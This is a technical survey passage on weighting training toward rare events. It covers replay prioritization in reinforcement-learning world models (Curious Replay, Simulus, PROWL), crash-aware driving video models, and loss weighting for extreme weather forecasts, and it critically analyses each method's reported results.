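Kauvar and colleagues wanted agents from the Dreamer family, which includes DreamerV3, to adapt when their environment changes. In one test, an agent with no external reward explored an empty arena, and a magenta ball appeared after 500,000 steps. The agent's replay buffer soon held tens of thousands of steps in which the ball was visible, but its world model still failed to represent the ball. Emptying the buffer when the ball appeared made the agent approach it much sooner, so the old data had been keeping the model from learning from the new data.

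The problem resembles the skid's, in that the examples are in the buffer but make up too small a share of training. Curious Replay raises that share with the priority

$$p_i = c\,b^{\,v_i} + \left(|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $v_i$ counts how often training has already used transition $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the world model's loss on it. The constants are $c = 10{,}000$, $b = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $b$, which has nothing to do with the correction exponent.) The first term falls by 30% with each visit and directs training to data the model has rarely used. The second directs it to data the model predicts badly.

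The visit-count term does not depend on what happened, so by itself it weights a skid and a safe crossing of the same age equally and does not distort the fitted odds. Only the loss term overweights the skid. The count term dominates for new data, but it falls below 10 after about 20 visits, and the loss term can then dominate.

Kauvar and colleagues also tested the agent on Crafter, an open-world survival game scored by how often the agent achieves goals such as collecting iron. The table compares the versions of the priority. The ball test counts environment steps until the agent's fifth collision with the ball, so lower is better.

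| Sampling | Steps to fifth contact with the ball | Crafter score (DreamerV3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 370,000 | 14.5 |
| Temporal-difference error | slightly fewer than uniform | 17.0 |
| Visit count only | 220,000 | 16.2 |
| Model loss only | 180,000 | 17.3 |
| Both (Curious Replay) | 50,000 | 19.4 |

The Crafter scores for DreamerV3 are averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 2.7, so the gain from 14.5 to 19.4 is unlikely to be chance. The older DreamerV2 gained much less, scoring 11.7 with uniform replay and 12.0 with Curious Replay at the default settings, and tuning raised this to about 13. When the researchers trained the model eight times as often, Curious Replay reached 15.7 and uniform replay 11.0, so the extra training helped only with Curious Replay.

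In Crafter, the priority worked as intended. Shortly after DreamerV3 first found iron, Curious Replay had trained about six times as often as uniform sampling would have on steps in which the agent held iron. These steps were rare and new, but the paper does not report how accurately the model predicted them.

On the DeepMind Control Suite, 20 simulated control tasks whose rules never change, the average return was almost the same, 735 with Curious Replay and 740 without. The average hides large differences between tasks:

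| Task (DreamerV3) | Curious Replay | Uniform replay |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped walk | 751 | 353 |
| Cheetah run | 853 | 729 |
| Finger spin | 558 | 819 |
| Pendulum swingup | 566 | 806 |
| Cartpole swingup, sparse reward | 346 | 793 |

Each Curious Replay result averages three seeds, and the uniform replay results come from an earlier publication, so some of the differences may be noise. Kauvar and colleagues suggest that the method helps with complex locomotion and fails on swing-up tasks with rare rewards. With DreamerV2, the average over all tasks fell from 716 to 644.

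The model showed no sign of forgetting older situations. After the ball was removed again, the model's error on recordings with the ball did not rise, whereas emptying the buffer at that point made it much worse. In five tasks where the background image changed and later changed back, returns after the reversal were similar to those with uniform replay.

### Simulus and a language-conditioned game agent

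Cohen and colleagues call Curious Replay promising but hard to tune and lacking robust evidence, while Kauvar and colleagues describe it as fairly insensitive to its settings. Kauvar and colleagues' own tests partly support both views. Every setting beat uniform replay, but the number of steps before the agent's fifth contact with the ball ranged from 50,000 to 250,000 across settings, and they ran only two seeds at each one.

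Simulus uses a simpler priority. Its world model turns each observation into a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and the buffer stores the latest loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ on each example $i$. Simulus samples a fixed fraction of each batch with probability proportional to $e^{\mathcal{L}_i}$ and the rest uniformly. New examples start with a high stored loss.

If the loss covered only the skid, $e^{\mathcal{L}_i}$ would equal 1 divided by the probability the model gave to what happened. Training entirely on prioritized draws would then fit the square root of the true odds, so the model would give a 3.1% probability to a skid that happens 0.1% of the time. The uniform draws reduce this distortion, and averaging the loss over tokens reduces it much more. In Craftax, one of the benchmarks, an observation contains 444 tokens. If the model gives one of them a probability of 1%, that token's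 loss is 4.6, but it adds only about 0.01 to the average, which makes the example about 1% more likely to be drawn. A hazard that changes a small part of the observation would therefore hardly change the example's priority.

Simulus trains its policy on sequences that the world model imagines. It samples their starting points uniformly, so prioritized sampling affects only the world model's training. Curious Replay starts the policy's imagined sequences from the same prioritized batch that trains the world model, so they begin more often in unfamiliar or badly predicted situations.

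An earlier version of the paper, which calls the agent M³, describes an ablation that switches off each component to test its contribution on eight Atari games and eight control tasks. All the components helped, including prioritized replay, but the reward for exploring uncertain situations mattered most, especially on the control tasks. The eight Atari games were ones where the full agent had already shown significant improvement, so the ablation probably overstates the benefit across all games. It also measures the agent's score, not the world model's accuracy on rare transitions.

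The language-conditioned world model of Nguyen and Lee uses both the count-based and the loss-based priority from Curious Replay to keep failed episodes in training once they become rare. The square-root class weights described earlier multiply the effect of this replay. If a losing episode has a class weight of 4.5 and replay also draws it three times as often, it has 13.5 times the influence of an episode without either adjustment. If the priority also uses the weighted training loss, the class weight counts twice. An engineer who later wants to correct the odds of losing has to undo both adjustments, and the replay factor changes throughout training.

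### PROWL: searching for the model's failures

Prioritized replay can only choose among recorded transitions. PROWL adds a policy that searches for new transitions the model predicts badly. Güzel and colleagues applied it to a 1.3-billion-parameter video world model of Minecraft, which predicts the next frames from past frames and the player's actions.

The model first trains on recordings of people searching for caves. In the second phase, a policy acts in the real game while the model predicts what the policy will see, and the policy is rewarded for the model's errors. To keep the policy from finding errors by behaving absurdly, it starts as a copy of VPT, a policy trained to play as people do, and its reward is reduced by $c_{\text{KL}}$ times its divergence from an unchanged copy of VPT.

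A buffer keeps the 256 trajectories with the highest score,

$$\text{score}(\tau) = z\bigl(\ell_{\text{latent}}\bigr) + \lambda\, z\bigl(\ell_{\text{motion}}\bigr) + \Delta \ell_{\text{latent}}$$

The latent error $\ell_{\text{latent}}$ is the root mean squared gap between the predicted and real frames in compressed form. The motion error $\ell_{\text{motion}}$ is the average gap between the predicted and real movement of each pixel from one frame to the next. The function $z$ expresses each error in standard deviations from the buffer's mean. The last term is the change in a trajectory's latent error since the previous scoring, so a trajectory that the model has learned to predict loses priority. (The main text says that the policy's reward is this whole score, while an appendix says that it is the latent error alone.)

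Every 24 rounds, the model trains on examples drawn with equal probability from the buffer and the original human recordings, so the 256 or fewer trajectories selected for the buffer have as much influence as all the human recordings. These updates change only the 280 million parameters that handle actions. The researchers then rescore every trajectory in the buffer.

The motion error matters because a frame can look right even when the movement is wrong. In one recording, the pretrained model and PROWL nearly tied on three measures of appearance during a few frames of combined walking and turning, but the pretrained model's motion error was two to three times PROWL's.

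The comparison model went through the same second phase, with the same number of updates and mixture of data, but its trajectories came from the unchanged VPT policy. Güzel and colleagues tested all three models on 300 recordings of people doing three other Minecraft tasks. The table also gives the errors on the 30 recordings that the pretrained model predicted worst. The last column is computed from the reported errors.

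| Error (lower is better) | Pretrained only | Trained further with unchanged VPT | PROWL | PROWL's gain over unchanged VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, all recordings | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 2.5% |
| Latent, hardest 10% | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 1.6% |
| Motion, all recordings | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 | 3.9% |
| Motion, hardest 10% | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 | 6.9% |
| Perceptual, all recordings | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.8% |
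| Perceptual, hardest 10% | 0.672 | 0.641 | 0.633 | 1.3% |

The paper's claim that PROWL's advantage widens on the hardest recordings holds for motion error but not for latent error, where the advantage shrinks and was only 1.0% on the hardest quarter. Most of the improvement over the pretrained model came from further training with ordinary VPT play, which accounts for about 70% of the drop in motion error on the hardest recordings and over 80% of the drop in latent error.

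PROWL's advantage over this baseline measures the benefit of searching for failures, not of prioritized replay, because both use the same priorities. The baseline's gain over the pretrained model combines the effects of new data, extra training and prioritization. Training on the same trajectories with uniform sampling would isolate the effect of the priorities, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

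On new recordings from the original cave-search task, PROWL's latent error was 0.526, compared with 0.544 for the baseline and 0.557 for the pretrained model. Focusing on failures did not reduce accuracy on the original data, which the researchers attribute to drawing half of each training mixture from the original recordings. However, these figures come from a different configuration than the one in the table, with a stronger penalty ($c_{\text{KL}} = 1.5$ instead of 1.0) and more weight on motion ($\lambda = 0.25$ instead of 0.10). The paper does not show that a single configuration achieves both these results and those in the table.

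That second configuration also had a 5.8% lower latent error than the baseline on failures found by policies from other configurations. After about ten seconds of continuous prediction, its perceptual error was 6.7% lower, while the baseline had not improved on the pretrained model. The first configuration reduced motion error by 9.1% on 27 action combinations that were absent from both the human recordings and the baseline's buffer. Some gain is expected there because only PROWL had trained on such combinations.

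With a weaker penalty, $c_{\text{KL}} = 0.5$, the search failed. The policy learned to swing the camera at about twice the speed of the other policies because that reliably produced large errors. The buffer's errors stayed high throughout training, and the policy contributed nothing to the 27 new combinations. Güzel and colleagues consider the camera movements learnable in principle but a waste of the model's capacity. A fast turn also reveals terrain that no earlier frame showed, so the model probably can't eliminate all of the error.

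The researchers ran each configuration with a single random seed so that they could compare more settings. Gains of 2% to 7% on 30 recordings may therefore come partly from chance. All the tests took place in Minecraft, and none measured whether the model helped a planner or policy make better decisions.

### Unpredictable transitions and learning progress

A large error may come from an outcome that no model could predict. PROWL's camera failure is one form of this problem, which also affects focal loss. Suppose 1% of transitions depend on a coin flip, so their loss stays at 0.69 however long the model trains, while the loss on all other transitions has fallen to 0.01. With a loss-based priority at $\alpha = 0.7$, the coin-flip transitions would make up about 16% of training draws, although the model has nothing left to learn from them. Schaul and colleagues warn of the same problem with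 temporal-difference errors when rewards are random.

Kauvar and colleagues argue that their method largely avoids getting stuck on unpredictable noise. An exploring agent can watch a noisy screen forever, but a replayed transition is a fixed record that the model can learn to fit. This is true if the network can memorize its data, but memorizing one random outcome does not help it predict the next. If the model cannot tell the inputs apart, as when it receives only position and speed, it cannot even memorize the outcomes.

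Curious Replay did as well as uniform replay in another test, where a walking robot moved in front of a background that changed to a random image at every step. The noise was in every transition, however, so it added a similar amount to every loss and hardly changed which transitions had the highest priority. A noisy background in only some of the recordings would be a harder test.

Schaul and colleagues describe the ideal priority as expected learning progress, meaning how much the agent can currently learn from a transition. The error is only a stand-in for this. Once a model predicts 50% for a coin flip, it can make no more progress on it, so the coin flip would lose its priority by that measure. In the toy problem, the idealized learner chose the transition whose update most reduced the total error, but it needed to know the result of each possible update in advance.

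How fast the loss on each transition falls is a misleading measure of learning progress when hazards are random. If the fitted skid probability rises from the true 0.1% to 2.8%, the loss on every recorded skid falls from 6.9 to 3.6. This looks like rapid progress, but the model has become worse, because its average loss over all crossings has risen by 0.024. Only the change in average loss would show that replaying more skids had stopped helping.

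The change term in PROWL's score lowers the priority of trajectories on which the model is improving, whereas a learning-progress priority would raise it. Suppose the latent error has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 on one trajectory and stayed at 0.9 on another whose outcomes are random. A learning-progress priority would favor the first, but PROWL's score subtracts 0.3 from the first and nothing from the second. The term therefore removes solved cases but not unsolvable ones. PROWL relies on the penalty for departing from human-like play to keep those out.

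An engineer could instead use held-out data to measure learning progress for groups of similar states and actions. All crossings of the icy bridge would then share one priority, whether or not they ended in a skid, and would gain priority only while predictions for them were still improving. Because this priority depends only on the state and action, it doesn't distort the skid probability. With camera images, however, someone has to decide which crossings are similar.

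### Hard, new and costly transitions

Curious Replay, Simulus and PROWL favor transitions that are new, badly predicted or both. Their priorities for the world model don't account for how serious a mistake would be, so a skid would gain priority only for being new or badly predicted. None of the three papers reports hazard recall, false alarms or calibration, so the gains in Crafter and Minecraft do not show how well a model trained this way would predict skids.

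Temporal-difference error is more closely tied to the penalty for a skid. If that penalty is 5,000 and the value function has learned the average, a safe crossing has an error of 5 and a skid an error of 4,995. At $\alpha = 0.6$, training draws the skid about 63 times as often. The ratio is the same at a penalty of 500, because both errors shrink in proportion, but a higher penalty raises the priority of every crossing relative to transitions elsewhere. Schaul and colleagues clipped errors to between −1 and 1 in their Atari experiments, which would give the skid and the safe crossing equal priority at a penalty of 5,000.

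With DreamerV3 on Crafter, temporal-difference priorities scored higher than uniform replay but lower than Curious Replay. With DreamerV2, they scored slightly below uniform replay, at 10.8 against 11.7. Crafter rewards an agent for reaching new situations, so it favors a priority based on novelty. A task with rare, severe accidents might rank the methods differently. Kauvar and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can differ from what a task needs and suggest adding task-related priorities. For the bridge, such a priority could set how often training draws each crossing, and the full importance correction would keep the fitted skid rate at 0.1%.

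## Driving and weather models weighted towards dangerous events

Researchers who model traffic and weather predict real hazards, and several report accuracy on hazards alongside accuracy on everything else. The replay studies that used Crafter and Minecraft did not score hazards separately, and neither game includes anything like a skid.

### Driving models that predict safe endings

Recorded driving rarely contains a crash, and when a risky moment occurs, the driver usually resolves it safely. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison call this survivorship bias, because the training data show what follows a dangerous situation only in the cases that ended well.

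Two existing world models, Vista and GEM, were tested on 100 dashcam recordings from MM-AU, a dataset of accident videos. Both models generate future camera frames from the current frame and the path the car will take. In every recording, the car with the camera collides with something. Each model made predictions starting about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and was given the path the car really took. People then labelled every generated video as collision or no collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

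Recall rose as the impact came closer but stayed low for both models. Half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In nearly two thirds of the scenes, either the car in the video did not follow its given path, for example because it stopped, or the gap to the other road user never closed. In others, the other vehicle swerved or faded out of the video. Failing to follow the given path is the worst of these errors for planning, because a planner that evaluates "keep going" then receives the outcome of braking.

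### The neutral world model

The neutral world model changes both the data and the loss. It starts from a general video generator and trains on 7,700 clips of routine driving from the nuScenes dataset and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show a crash. Turns are rare in both datasets, so training repeats each turning clip five times. With this repetition, MM-AU supplies 51% of the training samples, and 41% of all samples show a crash.

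The loss is a squared error on the compressed video. In the second of two training stages, each position in it gets the weight

$$W = 1 + q\,\bar A$$

where $\bar A$ marks the regions that other road users occupy, and $q$ is 1 on frames for which the model also receives the positions of those road users as input, and 0 on other frames. The weight therefore depends only on what the model receives. It is an input weight, so it should not distort the predicted chance of a collision.

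The extra weight is also very small, if the code follows the published formula. The researchers scale $\bar A$ so that its squares add up to 1 over a whole clip, which has 25 × 40 × 64 = 64,000 positions in each channel. If road users evenly cover a tenth of these positions, each of those 6,400 gets an extra weight of $1/\sqrt{6400}$, so $W$ is 1.0125. If they cover a hundredth, $W$ is about 1.04.

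The data mix instead selects clips by how they ended. This has the same effect on the fitted model as a large outcome weight on crashes.

The table compares the share of generated videos that contain a collision. All three models received the starting frame and the car's path, but no information about how others would move.

| Test clips | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 accident scenes, 0.5 s before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
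| 50 collision-free MM-AU clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 collision-free nuScenes clips | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

A model that generated a crash every time would score 100% on the accident scenes (the forecaster's dilemma again), but the collision-free clips rule out that explanation. The clips from MM-AU are the better check because they look like the accident footage, and the model could have learned to associate that look with crashes. It generated crashes in 8% of these clips, against 86% of the accident scenes, which shows that it mostly responds to the traffic situation. The 8% is four clips out of 50, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%.

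Neither the MM-AU clips nor the nuScenes clips include the hardest case, a situation that looks dangerous but ends safely. The MM-AU clips come from the earliest part of each recording, before anything abnormal happens, and the nuScenes clips show routine driving. A clip of a pedestrian who steps towards the road and then stops would test whether the model has become too pessimistic. Near misses also seem to be scarce in its training data, where most dangerous-looking clips end in a crash.

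False collisions matter more when real collisions are as rare as they are in ordinary driving. If one moment in 1,000 leads to a collision, a false-collision rate of 8% means that only about 1% of predicted collisions are real.

On routine clips from both datasets, the neutral world model matched or beat Vista and GEM on three measures of video quality. The comparison somewhat favors the neutral model, which had trained on other recordings from the same two datasets, while Vista and GEM ran with their released weights.

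No experiment in the paper or its supplement separates the effect of the data mix on recall from that of the loss weight. The only ablation retrains the model without the box term and measures how closely generated road users follow prescribed movements in 158 nuScenes scenes with synthetic conflicts. Road users generated by the full model followed them more closely, especially pedestrians. No version of the same model was trained on routine driving alone or with a different share of crashes, so the rise from 9% to 86% may also reflect other differences between the systems.

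The crash clips are still the most likely cause. The box term is tiny under the published formula, and it was switched off whenever the model trained without box positions, which is how the model ran in the accident tests. Vista and GEM resemble the weather model that was trained without major cyclones and could not forecast them. PROWL's experiments also changed the data and the emphasis together, so they can't separate the two effects either.

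### From collision videos to collision probabilities

A planner that weighs risks needs to know how likely a collision is, but the researchers did not test whether the model gets this probability right. They generated only one video per input, so the 86% recall is an average across scenes. The model could give every accident scene an 86% chance of a collision, or it could always generate a collision in 86% of the scenes and never in the other 14%.

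The two possibilities need very different corrections. Suppose that in ordinary driving 0.1% of comparable moments end in a crash. A training mix with 41% crashes then multiplies the odds of a crash by about 690. Dividing the odds by that factor reduces an 86% crash probability to 0.9%, whereas a collision that was already certain stays certain. Generating many videos for each scene would show which case applies, but each video takes 23 seconds on a single GPU, so 100 videos take almost 40 minutes.

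Even then, dividing by one factor would be wrong, because the rule applies only if the mix changed nothing except how common crashes are. Here, all the crashes also come from one source of footage. About 80% of the MM-AU training samples show a crash and none of the nuScenes samples do, so the inflation probably differs between the two sources.

Generating the videos adds another distortion. At each step, the system compares its own prediction with that of the original video generator, which does not receive the car's path, and multiplies the difference by a factor that rises from 1 on the first frame to 9 on the last. This strengthens the path's influence, but the videos no longer follow the distribution fitted in training, so the share that contain a collision is not the model's fitted probability of a collision.

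Calibration may still be possible. An engineer could count collisions in many videos of each scene, then fit a correction curve on held-out driving that includes near misses and crashes at their natural rates. This requires a large amount of driving data, or a trusted accident rate from another source to set the overall level.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers themselves use the model without probabilities. For each candidate path, the system generates one video, detects road users in it and estimates how close they come. If the gap falls to 0.5 m or less, the system multiplies the path's score by a factor of at most one half, and the factor is smaller the earlier this happens. The rest of the score rewards safe distances, suitable progress and smooth driving.

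One test used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM driving benchmark in which two driving policies proposed different paths and only one succeeded. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 1, the successful paths averaged 0.959 and every failed path scored below 0.2. Choosing between the paths with Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral world model gave 0.783. These averages imply that Vista led to the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the neutral world model in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% for random choice.

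The other test used a research van and a pedestrian dummy on a cart, in six trials that supplied 60 camera frames. The safety operator's driving defined the right choice. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista led to the right choice in all 30 frames and the neutral world model in 27. The neutral model's three errors were unnecessary braking in the last frame before the crossing. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral world model led to braking in all 30 frames and Vista in 9.

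The van moved slowly, at about 2 to 4 m/s, and frames from the same trial are not independent. The dummy crossed in every trial, so a rule that brakes for any pedestrian entering the road would also have scored perfectly in the second stage. The test does show that the ability to predict conflicts carried over to a camera and site not used in training.

(*World Engine* (2026) uses synthesized hazards for a different purpose, to train the driving policy instead of the dynamics model.)

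### Weights from the car's own controller

*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe et al., 2022) weights the training loss. Its model predicts the paths of pedestrians, and a separate controller uses those predictions to set the car's speed. Likelihood training gives a pedestrian behind the car as much weight as one ahead of it, though only the one ahead is likely to matter.

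To find out who matters, they run the controller on the recorded paths of all pedestrians, which gives an output $u$. They then replace one pedestrian's recorded path with a path sampled from the model, keep everyone else's, and run the controller again to get $\hat u_n^k$. The weight on pedestrian $n$ is the largest change over $K$ samples:

$$w_n = \max_{k \le K} \left\| u - \hat u_n^k \right\|_1$$

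They used ten samples in training. The method only needs to run the controller, so it works with controllers whose gradients are unavailable.

This is an outcome weight, because $u$ depends on what the pedestrian actually did. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one case out of 1,000, and the controller's output changes by the same amount whenever the recorded and sampled paths disagree about whether the pedestrian crosses. A recorded crossing gets nearly the full weight, since the pedestrian stays on the pavement in almost every sample. A recorded non-crossing gets weight only if the pedestrian crosses in at least one of the ten samples. The trained model then predicts a crossing probability of about 1%, ten times the true rate. If the weight is the average change instead of the largest, the predicted probability is 3.1%.

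McAllister and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator, where a car drives 200 m past pavements from which pedestrians sometimes cross. The table gives results over 100 drives for models with the same architecture and for the simulator's true distribution of pedestrian movements. Displacement error is the average distance between predicted and real positions.

| Training objective | Collisions | Displacement error (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
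|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11 | 2.09 | 9.97 |
| Likelihood, weighted by average control change | 7 | 2.29 | 8.86 |
| Likelihood, weighted by largest control change | 1 | 2.14 | 9.46 |
| Likelihood, weighted by the controller's gradient at the predicted path | 4 | 1.98 | 9.53 |
| Control error only | 14 | 3.48 | 10.45 |
| True distribution (no training) | 2 | 1.58 | 10.54 |

The best weight cut collisions from 11 to 1 in 100 drives and barely changed average accuracy. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain the gap between 1 and 4 collisions, and the paper gives only one result for each method. Training only on the controller's error, without likelihood, did worst on both collisions and average accuracy.

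Part of the gain may come from overestimating crossings. McAllister and colleagues made pedestrians cross more often in the test than in training, so an inflated probability was closer to the truth. The trained models also drew only one sample per pedestrian at test time, which makes a rare crossing easy to miss unless the model overestimates its probability. The researchers do not report false alarms, but the car drove 5% slower with the best weight and 11% slower with the average-change weight, which is consistent with braking more often for people who stayed on the pavement.

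### Forecasting the average and missing the gale

Weather forecasting models are dynamics models without actions. They predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then take that prediction as the next input. Learned models now beat physics-based ones on overall accuracy, but according to the systematic review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the evidence on extreme events is less clear. The review attributes learned models' difficulty with extreme events to squared error and similar losses, which reward overall accuracy at the expense of rare events.

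Suppose a model outputs a single wind forecast for a place with a 30% chance of a 20 m/s gale tomorrow and an 8 m/s wind otherwise. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 11.6 m/s, which is too low to trigger a warning set for 17 m/s. Giving gales a weight of 7 raises the forecast to 17 m/s and triggers the warning on every such day, but 70% of those warnings are false. If the chance of a gale is 1%, the weight must be 297, and 99% of the warnings are false. A weight small enough to leave ordinary forecasts unchanged may therefore never trigger a warning.

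### A mild weight in a global weather model

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ExtremeCast*, penalize underestimated extremes more heavily than other errors. Their loss, Exloss, is squared error with a weight of 100/81, or 1.23, wherever the true value lies in the top or bottom tenth and the forecast is not extreme enough. Everything else has a weight of 1. (The final formula in the paper squares the factor once more, which would make it 1.52.)

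They derive the factor from extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of maxima, by requiring that small underestimates and small overestimates of a maximum receive the same total penalty. But solving their condition numerically gives about 1.03, so 1.23 is better understood as a value that worked in practice.

The full system also uses a diffusion model, which generates detail by removing noise, to refine the surface forecasts. ExBooster, a final step that needs no training, adds random noise to the forecast 50 times, sorts all the resulting values and reassigns them by rank, which raises the highest values and lowers the lowest. The ablation evaluates five-day forecasts with the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), where a perfect score is 1.

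| Version | Hottest 0.5% of temperatures | Strongest 0.5% of winds |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.564 | 0.430 |
| Exloss | 0.622 | 0.516 |
| Squared error, diffusion and ExBooster | 0.695 | 0.578 |
| Exloss and diffusion | 0.693 | 0.552 |
| Exloss, diffusion and ExBooster | 0.711 | 0.606 |

Exloss, the training weight, raised the wind score by 0.086 on its own but by only 0.028 when added to the other two steps. ExBooster, which stretches the forecasts after training, raised the score by 0.054 when added to the other two, so it contributed more to the full system's performance on strong winds than Exloss did.

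Xu and colleagues do not report false alarms separately, and SEDI can hide an increase. With a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, it is

$$\mathrm{SEDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H - \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}{\ln F + \ln H + \ln(1-F) + \ln(1-H)}$$

A forecast with a 50% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate scores 0.77 on the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI). A forecast with a 70% hit rate and a 3% false alarm rate scores 0.85, but for an event with a 0.5% base rate, the share of warnings that are correct falls from 20% to about 10%.

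The full system's average error was comparable to that of the best learned models and lower than that of the leading physics-based model. The ablation does not report average error, so the effect of Exloss itself on it remains unclear. The comparisons with other systems also use data from 2018, which the paper lists as part of its validation set, and tuning on that set could make the results look better than they would on unseen data. For some variables the system slightly overestimates extremes, which Xu and colleagues consider useful for disaster warnings. Forecasters could also add that margin by adjusting the warning threshold, where users can see it.

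### Better wind errors, worse detection

*TailWeather* (2026) introduces a dataset that scores how extreme the weather is in each grid cell on each day, and reports an experiment with the opposite outcome. A small network learned to correct finished FourCastNet forecasts, with more weight on cells and days with higher scores. The correction reduced the error of seven-day wind forecasts by 30% to 55%, but the SEDI for extreme events got worse for every hazard, lead time and test year, by as much as 0.45 for extreme wind one day ahead.

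The experiment does not establish why, but the gale example suggests one possibility. A correction trained on pointwise error pulls uncertain forecasts towards the average, which lowers the error but also moves forecasts of strong wind below the threshold. The weight on extremes may have been too mild to prevent this. The experiment tested only a correction added to a fixed model, so weighting extremes while training FourCastNet itself might have a different effect.

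### Larger weights and how to restrain them

Models that forecast rain a few hours ahead have used far larger weights. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026), a paper on the HRRRCast model, cites schedules that weight the heaviest rain up to 800 times as much as ordinary conditions. If a location has a 0.1% chance of heavy rain, a model trained on squared error with that weight would forecast a value 44% of the way from ordinary conditions to heavy rain.

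HRRRCast's developers replaced an earlier weighting function with one that levels off at a cap, because under the earlier one the loss on the most intense samples could grow without limit. They describe their weighting as a partial solution and add that such weights may be less necessary when the training data already concentrate on thunderstorms.

Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, studied the problem in simulated turbulent flows, where sudden extremes are hard to predict. Their output-weighted loss divides each squared error by $p_y(y)$, the density of the true value $y$ in the data, so that rare values count as much as common ones. They found that it often leads models to predict extremes too often. Their adjusted loss adds a second term, which grows when the predicted value $\hat y$ is rarer than the true one:

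$$\left(\frac{1}{p_y(y)} + \frac{p_y(y)}{p_y(\hat y)}\right)(y - \hat y)^2$$

Suppose ordinary values have a density of 1 and extreme values a density of 0.001. The two losses then apply these weights:

| True value | Predicted value | Output-weighted loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 1 | 2 |
| Extreme | Ordinary (a miss) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary | Extreme (a false alarm) | 1 | 1,001 |
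| Extreme | Extreme | 1,000 | 1,001 |

If extremes occur in one case out of 1,000 and the model cannot distinguish those cases from the rest, the first loss is the same whether it always or never predicts an extreme. The adjusted loss is about 1,000 times as large for always predicting one as for never predicting one. The second term therefore restores a penalty for false alarms while keeping the emphasis on misses. Rudy and Sapsis report that their losses significantly improved predictions of extreme events in two simulated flows. The method requires estimating the density, which becomes difficult when the model predicts many numbers at once, as weather and driving models do.

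Training on a proper weighted score avoids the bias, because the true distribution remains the best fit. The evidence for such scores described earlier came from comparing finished forecasts, but Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) used them in training in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They also tried adding a penalty for poor calibration in the tail. Changing the loss improved calibration for extreme winds but made it somewhat worse for more common winds. A model flexible enough to fit the true distribution would not face this tradeoff, so the result suggests that the model's capacity or form limited the forecasts.

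| Study | Weight | Result on hazards | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* | 41% of training samples show crashes; up to a few percent extra loss weight on road users | Collision recall 86%, against 9% and 12% for older models; false collisions 8% on similar footage, against 2% | Video quality on routine driving equal or better |
| McAllister and colleagues | Largest change in the car's control | Collisions fell from 11 to 1 in 100 drives | Displacement error 2.14 m, against 2.09 m; car 5% slower |
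| Xu and colleagues | 1.23 on underestimated extremes | Score for the strongest winds rose from 0.43 to 0.52 | Full system comparable to the best models; cost of the weight alone not measured |
| *TailWeather* | Higher on cells and days with more extreme weather | Detection worse in every test, by up to 0.45 | Seven-day wind error 30% to 55% lower |
| Rudy and Sapsis | Inverse density of the true value, plus a term for false alarms | Extreme events predicted more accurately | Without the added term, extremes often predicted too often |
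| Wessel and colleagues | Proper weighted scores | Better calibration for extreme winds | Worse calibration for common winds |
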